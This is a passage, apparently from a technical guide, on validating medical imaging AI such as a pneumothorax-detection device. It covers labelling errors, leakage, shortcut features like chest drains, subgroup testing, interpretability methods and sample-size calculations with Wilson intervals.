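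Both calculations assume that the model's errors are unrelated to those in the labels. A fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. If the readers mistook skin folds for collapsed lungs in both the training and the test set, the model would learn to flag them and the test would count those flags as correct. With 20 skin folds and 20 real cases, the model's measured sensitivity and specificity could both be 100% while half of its flags were wrong.

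Simple agreement between readers can hide errors on this scale. Two readers who each independently mislabel 2% of healthy patients will agree on about 96% of the 1,000 X-rays. But each will mark about 40 as positive, and only about 20 of those will be the same X-rays. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, would be about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Teams should therefore report kappa, or the agreement on positive cases, alongside the overall percentage.

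### Building a reference standard

If readers made these errors independently, adding a third reader and taking a majority vote would remove most of them. Two of the three would mislabel the same healthy patient in about one in 1,000 X-rays, and the perfect model's measured sensitivity would recover to about 95%. In practice, the vote removes fewer errors because a radiologist is more likely to misread an X-ray that another has misread.

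Adjudication, in which the readers discuss their disagreements until they agree, can help because one of them may have noticed a sign that the others missed. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists set the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. Each reader should record an answer alone before the discussion, or the others may adopt the most senior person's opinion. The FDA draft recommends independent assessments for this reason. The agency also asks manufacturers to report the readers' qualifications, what information they had, how much they disagreed with each other or with themselves, and how unclear cases were handled.

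A panel that reads the same X-ray as the model cannot find a collapsed lung that the X-ray does not show. This limit is tolerable for a device that sorts a radiologist's queue, because moving an X-ray forward helps little if the radiologist then sees nothing on it. Showing that a model detects collapsed lungs that radiologists miss would require a better test, such as a CT scan taken soon after the X-ray.

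Doctors don't scan everyone, however, and their choice of patients can bias the result. In the extreme case, a hospital scans only the patients the device flagged and counts the rest as healthy. Any case the device missed is then recorded as healthy, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. A team can reduce it by checking whether unscanned patients came back or needed a drain within a few days. This follow-up has its own errors, because a small collapse may heal unnoticed and a new one may develop after the X-ray, so the team has to choose the time window before it looks at the results.

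An evaluation cannot show that a model is more accurate than the reference standard used to label the data. Many developers compared their COVID-19 models with the PCR swab test while using swab results as the labels. Whenever the swab missed an infection that the model detected, the model's correct diagnosis was counted as an error.

### Balance

Balance is the mix of diagnoses and patients in the data. Labelling errors distort the results much less when half of the 1,000 X-rays in a test set show a collapsed lung. Mislabelling 2% of the 500 healthy patients adds only 10 false cases, and a perfect model's measured sensitivity is 98%. But the even mix also raises the share of the example device's flags that are correct, from 16% in the hospital to 90% in the test set. A team that adds extra cases to its test set should therefore recalculate that share using the hospital's true rate of collapsed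 lung.

A dataset with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients can still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues cite an analysis that found that 93.6% of the patients in the training data for DeepMind's acute kidney failure model were men, although the model was meant for both sexes.

The team should also tabulate the diagnosis against every recorded feature. If portable machines produced 90% of the images of collapsed lungs but only 20% of the images of healthy chests, the model can score well by recognising the machine. Developers create the same problem when they take positive images from one collection and negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes this as nearly the worst possible confounding.

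### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model learns from the test data or from information it won't have in use. Either way, the model performs better in the test than it will in practice.

One common cause of inflated test results is having the same patient in both the training and the test set. If 500 patients have four X-rays each and a developer puts a random 20% of the images in the test set, more than 99% of the test images will come from a patient who also appears in training. The model may then recognise a patient's ribs or pacemaker and reproduce the diagnosis from the training data. Partial overlap can also inflate the results. If 40 of the 100 collapsed lungs in a test set belong to patients from the training set, and the model flags all 40, a measured sensitivity of 94% means it flagged 54 of the other 60, so its sensitivity for new patients is only 90%.

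To detect this, the team lists the patient identifiers in each set and confirms that none appears in both. If some images have no identifier, or some patients have several, the team can compute a fingerprint of each image, a short code that barely changes when someone resizes or compresses the file, and inspect any pairs that match across the two sets. Dividing the data by patient before any other step prevents most of this overlap. When data come from several public collections, the team also has to trace each image to its original source, because one collection may contain another.

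Features recorded after the diagnosis leak the answer more directly. A model that predicts sepsis from hospital records may learn from an antibiotic order that a doctor placed because she already suspected sepsis. To prevent this, the team can set the time at which the device must give its answer, look up when each input entered the record, and delete everything entered later. Obermeyer's algorithm passes this check, because its inputs come from the year before the costs it predicts. A timestamp may not show when a reading was taken, since a nurse may enter a 9 a.m. reading at noon. The team can also train a small model on each input alone and ask a clinician to explain any input that predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly. A chest drain in an X-ray leaks the diagnosis just as the antibiotic order does, and comparing the time of each X-ray with the time of treatment would have exposed the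 problem before training.

Developers can also leak the test set by looking at it. Hawkins and colleagues want a separate team to hold the verification data and hide all information about it from the developers, because a developer who knows which X-ray failed can adjust the model until that X-ray passes without fixing the general weakness that caused the failure. An outsider can check that the teams stayed separate using a log of who opened the data and how often anyone scored a model on it. Test data can also leak during preparation, if the formula for filling in missing blood pressures uses the test patients too. Rerunning the preparation without the test files should give exactly the same formula.

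### How often researchers skipped these checks

The COVID-19 pandemic produced hundreds of models within months, and a review of them gives an idea of how often such checks fail. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, searched for papers from January to early October 2020 on models that used chest X-rays or CT scans. The published review covers 62 studies and found none of the models fit for clinical use. The detailed counts here come from the 2020 version, which covers 61 studies. The reviewers had excluded 258 others, mostly because they described their methods too poorly to reproduce.

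The reviewers used PROBAST, a checklist for the risk of bias in studies of prediction models. They rated 54 of the 61 papers at high risk in at least one area, and the other 7 as unclear in at least one. Patient selection was the worst area, with 45 papers at high risk and only 6 at low risk. In 16 papers, the comparison group included pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five, and many of those papers did not mention this. A model trained on those images and on adults with COVID-19 may do little more than tell children from adults.

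The reviewers rated the labels somewhat better, with 24 papers at low risk, 26 unclear and 11 at high risk. Some were rated high because the researchers had derived the diagnosis from the same images given to the model. Researchers who used public collections usually had to trust whoever uploaded the images, since anyone could contribute and nobody confirmed the diagnosis. Only 13 papers reported a test on data from another source, and in one of them the "external" collection contained both training data sets.

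A high risk of bias does not prove that a result is wrong, and the review did not measure how much accuracy would fall once the faults were corrected. The papers were research written in an emergency, and many had not yet been peer-reviewed, so the proportions should not be applied to products that a regulator has cleared. But the 61 were the best documented of 319, and the excluded papers may well have been worse. The faults were also basic, and anyone who had looked up the ages in the children's collection would have found the problem there without training a model.

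### What carries over from epidemiology and laboratory medicine

Clinical epidemiologists named most of these faults before anyone trained a neural network on X-rays. Besides verification bias, they warn of spectrum bias, in which a test looks good because the study compared very sick people with very healthy ones, and incorporation bias, in which the test result helps decide the reference diagnosis. They recommend enrolling consecutive patients, hiding the test result from those who read the reference standard, and accounting for every patient who drops out. These remedies apply unchanged to learned models, because the biases come from the patients and the reference standard, not from how the test works.

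Their checklists need some adaptation for deep networks. PROBAST includes a question about whether the predictors could be biased, but Roberts and colleagues could not answer it for 38 of the 61 papers, because a deep network extracts its own features and nobody can list them. The checklist also calls for at least 20 patients with the outcome for each variable in the model. That rule makes little sense for a network with millions of weights, so the reviewers used their own thresholds, treating fewer than 500 positive images as high risk and more than 2,000 as low risk. They acknowledged that it is hard to know in advance how many examples a deep network needs.

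A labelling team can check its readers the way a medical laboratory checks its instruments. Laboratories run control samples with known values among the patients' samples, and repeat some measurements to see how much an instrument varies. The team can mix 50 X-rays with CT-confirmed answers into each reader's work, and a month later return another 50 that the reader has already labelled, without saying so. A reader who changes the answer on 5 of the 50 repeats has a repeat disagreement of 10%, which is far too high for a condition that affects 2% of patients. The confirmed X-rays are weaker controls than the samples with certified glucose concentrations that a laboratory can buy, because they come from patients whom a doctor had some reason to scan, and so may be easier or harder to read than the rest.

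## Finding out what the model relies on

The chest drain in the pneumothorax example has a real precedent. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, about what earlier papers had reported. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, so the team labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been treated.

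The gap alone does not prove that the network responds to the drain. The labels came from radiology reports and were probably more reliable for X-rays with drains, so wrong labels could explain part of the gap. The three figures also do not quite fit together. If the study had compared both groups with the same healthy X-rays, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91, so the calculations probably used somewhat different images. But *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also reports that performance fell on ChestX-ray14 and a second public collection, CheXpert, when the researchers excluded images with drains. Whatever the cause, the network performed much worse on the untreated patients.

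### Why a test set can miss a shortcut

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so a feature that predicts the label in one also predicts it in the other. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

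A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861 on the first test. When each institution's patients were tested separately, the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from telling the institutions apart. A separate network trained to identify the institution did so correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays.

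A network can recognise the hospital, but the pneumonia network may not have done so. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two institutions, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the institutions. When both institutions had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on patients from the training institutions. When one had roughly ten times the other's rate, the score rose on patients from those institutions but not in Indiana. The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain because the data from there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia (the 95% interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885).

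Testing in a new hospital exposed that shortcut, but it cannot expose all of them. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks as many researchers had during the pandemic, with positive images from journal figures and websites and negative ones from the NIH. On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler models did no better, and the loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 in it.

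The half that remained on the external test did not all come from recognising signs of disease either. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both collections. If either feature is correlated with the diagnosis in both collections, a network that uses it will pass the external test as well.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The rule was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. External testing might never have exposed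 the problem, since data from any other hospital with the same practice would have confirmed the rule. The harm would have begun only when doctors followed the model and sent patients with asthma home.

### Looking for weak subgroups

The simplest check is to measure accuracy separately for each group of patients. Choosing the groups is difficult, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to do it.

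In schema completion, a clinician lists the clinically distinct forms of the condition before testing and labels the test set accordingly. This showed that a hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 and an overall sensitivity of 98.1% detected only 91.1% of cervical fractures and 90.0% of subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the 643 cases but about 7 of the 12 that the network missed. The method can find weaknesses only in the groups that the clinician listed.

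In error auditing, a clinician reads the false alarms and misses and looks for a pattern, which is how the drain was found. The method needs no list, but the clinician has to recognise the pattern, and a rare group may contribute too few errors to form one. The pneumothorax device missed 6 of 100 collapsed lungs, and 5 of those 6 were in untreated patients. An attentive clinician would probably notice that, but might not notice a pattern if the group the device handled poorly were only 2 patients with an unusual spine.

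The third way is to have a program search for groups. The developer feeds each collapsed-lung X-ray to the network and records the activity of its last layers as a long list of numbers. A clustering algorithm puts X-rays with similar lists together, and the developer compares the clusters' miss rates and asks a radiologist to look at the worst one. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method barely separated the images with metal hardware, which appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. In both experiments the researchers already knew which groups they hoped to find, so the results provide little evidence about whether a radiologist would have recognised an unknown group.

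Clustering images by a network's own activity has another weakness, which *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) calls a paradox. Training pushes a network to discard differences irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as slight noise from one type of detector. Noisy images may then fall into the same clusters as clean ones, even if the network does worse on the noisy ones.

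DomID, a software package in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, groups images without using the diagnostic network. It trains a separate network to compress each image and clusters the compressed versions, so it may keep differences that the diagnostic network discards. One of its five algorithms also takes a team's existing labels and looks for groups that those labels do not explain. The FDA reports meaningful clusters in two collections of tissue slides but acknowledges that this kind of search has no general measure of success.

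A developer should treat DomID as a source of ideas. The FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* states that the agency has not evaluated whether its tools suit any specific use. The code repository, *Domain Identification (DomId)*, has been archived since July 28, 2026, with a notice that nobody maintains it and that it should not be used in production.

A device may also do worse on a subgroup for a reason other than the trait that defines the subgroup. Suppose 90% of the men with collapsed lungs in the test set have a drain, but only 60% of the women do. The example device finds about 99% of cases with a drain and 75% of those without one, so its sensitivity would be 96% for men and 89% for women even if sex itself made no difference to its performance. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a similar effect in real data, where pneumothorax models performed significantly differently for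 men and women, but the difference was no longer significant when both sexes had the same share of drains.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by sampling the same mix of findings and labels from every demographic group before comparing the groups. The study tests models that answer questions about images in words. Its main result is that good average accuracy can hide failure on a particular finding, and this held up on a second pneumothorax collection in which a radiologist had outlined every collapse. A developer should report both the matched comparison, which helps to identify the cause, and the unmatched one, which shows how many women the device would miss.

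### Changing the suspected feature

A team that suspects a model relies on a certain feature can alter that feature and see whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues suspected the laterality marker, the letter a technician places on an X-ray to mark left or right, because its style differed between the COVID-positive and COVID-negative collections. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one.

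Any edit might disturb a network, so 1,000 random patches of the same size were also swapped for comparison. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the original swap, and only 4 raised the odds for the negative image as much. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually were in the positive collection, also raised the odds far more than most random patches did.

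A team could test the drain in the same way. In 1,000 X-rays without a collapsed lung, the example device raises 100 false alarms. Suppose it raises 340 after the team pastes a drain into the images, and 120 after the team instead pastes in a patch of ordinary tissue of the same size. The editing accounts for about 20 of the extra false alarms and the drain for the other 220. The team should also erase the drain from treated patients' X-rays, because a network might respond to an added drain but still detect a collapsed lung without one.

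Edited images can mislead if the edit leaves a visible seam or covers the edge of the lung, so comparing unedited images is a useful check. Doctors also use chest drains to remove fluid, so some patients have a drain but no collapsed lung. If the device flags 40% of them, compared with 10% of other patients without a collapse, the drain is a likely reason, although patients with drains are also sicker. X-rays of the same patient before and after treatment are better evidence, because a score that rises while the lung is re-expanding is hard to explain by the collapse itself.

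These tests work well for checking whether the output depends on the feature the team changed, in the images it used. They don't show whether the output also depends on features that nobody suspected.

### Predicting errors on patients the data lack

A subgroup with no patients in the test set has no accuracy to measure. DRAGen, another tool from the FDA's catalogue, tries to predict which kind of error a model will make on such patients. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models*, explain the method:

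1. Pick three test images from patients of the same subgroup, such as white women in their forties with COVID-19.
2. Blend the three in many different proportions, for example 50%, 30% and 20%, to make virtual images.
3. Run the model on the blends and record the share it assigns to each class.
4. Repeat with other trios (the study used 50 per subgroup) and average the results.

If most of the blends fall into one class, the method predicts that the model will favour that class on patients unlike those it was trained on. In one experiment, a COVID-19 model was trained only on Black and white patients in their forties and sixties. On new patients from those groups, it was right for about 64% of both the positives and the negatives, so an ordinary test showed no bias towards either class. Most of the blends were negative, however, and the method correctly predicted that the model would favour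 that class on patients of other ages and races. The AUC hardly changed for those patients, but the model was right for 75.7% of the negatives and only 57.2% of the positives.

The predictions were less useful when patients differed from the training data in only one respect. The blends suggested that a model trained to classify race would favour "white". But on patients whose ages were not represented in its training data, the model was right slightly more often for Black patients (78.6%) than for white ones (76.8%), a difference well within the variation between runs. Burgon and colleagues tested one type of network on images from one repository and did not vary the equipment or the hospital. The method also cannot rank two models by how well they generalise. The FDA adds that the tool works only for models with two output classes and that nobody knows how many images it needs.

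For the pneumothorax device, knowing only the direction of the likely errors would be useful. If the model often classifies blends of three X-rays of collapsed lungs as "no collapse", the team should expect it to miss cases in a new population. That would be a reason to collect untreated cases from that population before spending money on more healthy X-rays.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how strongly it influenced the output. DeGrave and colleagues made theirs using expected gradients, which changes a reference image step by step into the patient's X-ray and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also laterality markers, arrows left over from journal figures and the edges of the image. The researchers then did the marker swap to test whether the model relied on the markers, as the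 maps suggested.

A saliency map can look convincing even if it reveals nothing about the model. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, erasing what it learned, and draws the map again. If the new map looks much like the old one, the method is mostly tracing outlines in the image. Guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, failed the test, while Grad-CAM, which produces coarser maps, passed. A method that passes can still highlight the wrong place, because the test only checks whether its maps depend on the weights.

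*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Adriel Saporta and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. One group of radiologists outlined the abnormalities on chest X-rays, and the researchers measured how well the saliency methods and a second group of radiologists matched those outlines. Grad-CAM was the best of the methods overall but did worse than the second group, particularly on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, such as a thin rim of air beside the lung.

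When a map doesn't match the radiologists' judgment, the map may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something other than the abnormality. A team that discards every such map would also discard evidence that the network uses a shortcut.

Saliency maps also show which part of an image affects a network's output, but not which feature in that part it responds to. The tip of a chest drain often lies close to the trapped air, so a bright patch there could mean that the network has learned to detect either the collapsed lung or the drain.

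### Concepts and components inside the network

A concept test measures the model's sensitivity to a named feature instead of a location in the image. In the version Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, the team collects perhaps 50 X-rays with a drain and 50 without, and records the activity they cause in one layer of the network. A simple classifier then finds the direction in which the activity differs between the two sets. For each X-ray of a collapsed lung, the team calculates whether shifting the activity slightly in the "drain" direction would raise the model's score for collapsed lung.

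Suppose the step raises the score for 85 of 100 X-rays. The team repeats the procedure with pairs of randomly chosen sets, and if the resulting steps raise the score for about 50 of 100, the network is probably sensitive to drains. The result depends on the example images, though. Patients with drains are more often X-rayed lying down, with a portable machine, so the "drain" direction may partly be a "portable machine" direction. Choosing both sets from X-rays taken with the same type of machine and in the same posture reduces this risk. The team also has to name a concept before it can test for it.

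Newer methods are meant to derive the list of concepts from the network itself. SemanticLens, which Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues published in 2025, collects the images that most strongly activate each internal component. It then uses a second model, trained on images and text, to place the component in a space where similar meanings are close together. A user can search for "tube" and see which components respond to it and how much they contribute to a diagnosis. Dreyer and colleagues used it to check whether a melanoma classifier relied on the signs dermatologists look for, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and to find components tied to spurious features.

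Single components of a model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the model's internal activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. These features tend to be easier to interpret than single components. Ahmed Abdulaal and colleagues applied the technique to a chest X-ray model in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) and drafted radiology reports from the labelled features. This shows the features carry medical information, but a diagnostic model may contain such a feature and hardly use it.

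A label such as "tube" is therefore a hypothesis, which the team can test by switching the feature off and running the test set again. If the device then flags 62 of the 80 treated patients instead of 79, and still flags 15 of the 20 untreated ones, it was relying on that feature for many of the treated patients. If nothing changes, the label may be wrong, or another component may carry the same information. The second model may also mislabel features if it was trained on few chest X-rays, for example by calling a drain a wire. A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs the network's activity imperfectly, so part of what the network does is missing from the autoencoder's list of features.

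### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation. For the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues used a generalised additive model, which calculates a risk score for each input and adds up the scores. Each of the 46 inputs, such as age or heart rate, has a graph showing how much each value adds to the risk. The model also has ten terms for pairs of inputs. A doctor can inspect all 56 terms, and the graph for asthma again showed a lower risk for patients who had it.

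The researchers could repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing its graph. This might lower the measured accuracy slightly, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. Other graphs looked suspicious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive treatment. The risk was also lower for patients with no recorded blood urea, a kidney test, which suggests doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked well.

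The additive model was readable and about as accurate as the less readable models. On 4,352 test patients, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for the best of those models and 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so they were at most slightly better than the additive model. The project had nonetheless rejected the networks in favour of logistic regression because, although its members could have fixed the asthma problem, they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

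The approach suits tables of clinical measurements because each input already means something to a doctor. An X-ray is a grid of pixels, and a graph of how one pixel's brightness affects the risk would be useless. A developer could have one network detect named signs, such as a visible lung edge, and feed those to an additive model. The final step would be readable, but the detector might still mistake a tube for a lung edge.

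### Equal scores from different features

A good test score does not show what a model has learned, because many different models can have the same score. The example device found 79 of 80 treated patients and 15 of 20 untreated ones, a sensitivity of 94%. A second version that found 75 treated and 19 untreated patients would have the same sensitivity, but it would find 95% of the untreated patients instead of 75%.

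Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained copies of the same network on the same data, changing only the random initial weights. The copies scored almost equally on the usual test set but differed more under stress tests. In one experiment, the scores of models for diabetic eye disease varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Nothing in the training process favoured the copies that performed well on images from the new camera, so a developer would get one of them only by chance.

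Burgon and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 copies to account for this variation. This made their results steadier, but a developer who plans to sell a single copy has to test that copy, since it may behave differently from the average. Burgon and colleagues also cite earlier work in which their type of network varied less between random starts than DenseNet-121, the type used for the pneumonia, COVID-19 and chest-drain results above.

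A developer can measure the problem by training, say, ten copies and running the subgroup and drain-pasting tests on each. If overall sensitivity stays between 93% and 95% but sensitivity for untreated patients ranges from 72% to 93%, the training data do not determine which sign the network uses. The developer could choose the best copy, but would then have to confirm its score on a fresh test set. Adding untreated cases to the training data addresses the cause. The stress tests should then become written requirements for every retrained version.

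### Whether validation needs explanations

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be required before clinical use, because external tests can miss shortcuts. Burgon and colleagues, who work at the FDA, are more sceptical. They consider explanations one of several useful approaches, but say that transparency is ill-defined and that claims of explainability are hard to validate.

The case for behavioural tests is that they measure what matters to patients. If a device finds 95% of untreated collapsed lungs in every hospital, machine type and posture that the intended use covers, it is hard to see what harm a saliency map could reveal. Each explanation in this section also became convincing only after a behavioural test. For example, the highlighting of the markers could have been an artefact of the saliency method, and this became less plausible once the swap changed the output.

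However, a behavioural test can only check a feature that somebody has thought of. This is a small obstacle for a table of 46 inputs, because a tester can change each input in turn for every patient and would soon discover that adding asthma lowers the predicted risk. Changing one input at a time might miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together, but a computer can check pairs too. An X-ray has no such list of inputs, so a team that has never thought about laterality markers will not test the effect of swapping them.

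DeGrave and colleagues' demand for explanations is therefore too strong, but their reason for it is sound. A team validating an image model needs some way to find features it did not suspect the model was using, and an explanation method is one option. A radiologist made the most important discovery in this section, the drain, by examining the network's mistakes. Examining mistakes takes little effort and should come first. It fails when the test set contains no mistakes of the relevant kind, as with the asthma rule, where the predictions were right for the patients in the records. Then looking inside the model may be the only way to find the problem before use.

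Someone judging a developer's evidence can ask how the team searched for shortcuts, what it found, and which controlled test it ran on each suspected shortcut. Saliency maps with bright spots over the lungs don't provide this information. A confirmed shortcut doesn't automatically disqualify a device. Suppose a retrained version finds 92% of untreated collapsed lungs but still gives a higher score to any X-ray that shows a drain. It meets the sensitivity requirement, but some treated patients move ahead in the queue. The team should record the dependence, count those extra flags against the specificity limit, and repeat the test if the hospital begins to use drains more often.

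## Measuring accuracy on patients: sample size, subgroups and new hospitals

Once a team trusts its labels and has searched for shortcuts, it can measure how often the model is right. In the pneumothorax example, the developer has added untreated cases to the training data and must now show that the retrained device finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs in adults without a chest drain. A test on a few hundred patients only estimates the share the device finds, and a different few hundred would give a different estimate.

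### Fixing the pass rule before the test

The test plan states the limit, the patients, the number of cases and the rule for passing. A rule based only on the estimate is too lenient. If the limit is 90%, a device with a true sensitivity of 88% would still pass on about a third of test sets of 100 cases. The usual remedy is to require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above the limit. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

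The test patients should be consecutive patients from the setting named in the intended use. At 2% prevalence, finding 300 collapsed lungs takes about 15,000 X-rays. At ten cases a day, collecting 300 untreated ones takes 30 days if none has been treated yet, and 150 days if four in five already have a drain. Many developers therefore add cases from the archive. *DxGoals* (Nguyen and Pennello, 2024) explains that a study can estimate sensitivity and specificity from a test set with extra cases because neither depends on prevalence. The added cases still have to be as subtle as those in the queue.

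The developer then uses the test set once. A device whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has about a 2% chance of passing a 300-case test by luck. If the developer tests five such versions and reports the best, the chance can rise to about 9%.

### The Wilson interval

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is unreliable when errors are few. For a device that finds 40 of 40 cases, it runs from 100% to 100%, even though the device could still miss cases in other patients.

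The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by working backwards from the possible true values. It keeps every true sensitivity for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error which that sensitivity implies. For an observed share p in n cases, with z = 1.96, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

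For 40 out of 40, it runs from 91% to 100%.

Suppose the retrained device finds 282 of 300 untreated collapsed lungs, or 94%. If its true sensitivity were 90%, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1/300), or 1.7 percentage points. The result is 2.3 standard errors above 90%, so 90% falls outside the interval and the device passes. With 100 cases, the standard error would be 3 points, and a result of 94% would be only 1.3 standard errors above 90%.

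| Cases found | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval | Against the 90% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 282 of 300 | 94% | 91% to 96% | Passes |
| 94 of 100 | 94% | 88% to 97% | Undecided |
| 34 of 40, portable machines | 85% | 71% to 93% | Undecided |
| 15 of 20, first version, untreated | 75% | 53% to 89% | Probably fails |

The second row is the original test of the device, which passed only because the developer compared the estimate itself with the limit. The last row is marked "probably" because the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is more cautious, has an upper end of 91%.

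### How many cases to collect

An estimate of 94% clears the limit with 217 cases or more. But a device with a true sensitivity of 94% will often score a little lower by chance. With 300 cases it needs at least 281 detections, and it has only about a 65% chance of getting them. The standard formula for the number of cases is

n = ((1.96√(L(1 − L)) + b√(S(1 − S))) / (S − L))²

where L is the limit, S is the sensitivity the developer expects, and b is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing or 1.28 for a 90% chance. With a limit of 90% and an expected sensitivity of 94%, the developer needs about 390 cases for the first and 500 for the second. If the true sensitivity is 92%, an 80% chance takes about 1,670 cases. A developer with a small margin over the limit may find it cheaper to improve the model than to prove that it passes.

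The sample size in these formulas is the number of independent patients. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* assumes that no patient supplies more than one sample. Suppose the 300 X-rays came from 100 patients with three each. If the correlation between results from the same patient is 0.5, the 300 X-rays carry about as much information as 150 independent cases, and a result of 94% on 150 cases would not clear the limit. The simplest solution is to pick one X-ray per patient at random.

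### Subgroups

Of the 300 collapsed lungs, 40 come from portable machines, and the device finds 34 of them (85%). The interval of 71% to 93% is compatible with a device that meets the 90% requirement and with one that misses more than a quarter of these patients. The fact that the interval includes 90% therefore does not justify reporting that the device "performs acceptably on portable X-rays". If the rate stayed at 85%, about 140 portable cases would be enough to show that the device fails the requirement. The developer can leave portable machines out of the intended use until it has more cases.

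The FDA draft recommends evaluating performance across subgroups of the intended use, where it may differ by factors such as care setting, input device, sex and age. Holding every subgroup to the 90% limit would take about 390 cases in each. A team can instead set a lower floor for subgroups, and a floor of 80% takes only about 50 cases in each. The team has to base that floor on the hazard analysis, because a subgroup with a true sensitivity of 80% would have twice the miss rate that the main limit allows.

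Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If the device had a true sensitivity of 94% in each of ten subgroups, and each subgroup had 40 cases, the chance that at least one would score 85% or lower would be about one in four. A surprising result in a subgroup therefore needs to be checked on new cases from that subgroup.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the number of cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports results by age for a widely used sepsis model. The AUC was higher in patients under 34 (0.87) than in those over 69 (0.75), but at the alert threshold the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with 67% in the older group. The younger group had just 54 cases, but the Wilson interval for its sensitivity, 24% to 49%, is still below 67%.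 A subgroup table that listed only the AUC would have hidden how differently the single threshold performed in the two groups.

### Prevalence and the DxGoals tool

The share of the example device's flags that are correct depends on how common collapsed lungs are among the X-rays. That share is 16% in the hospital's queue but would be 70% in a test set of 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,200 without.

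The calculation also works in reverse, and FDA's free program *DxGoals* (2025) uses it to find the accuracy required for an acceptable risk. The user enters the prevalence, along with the highest acceptable risk of disease after a negative result, the lowest risk that justifies action after a positive result, or both. The program uses the rule that the odds of disease after a result equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity for a negative result and sensitivity/(1 − specificity) for a positive one.

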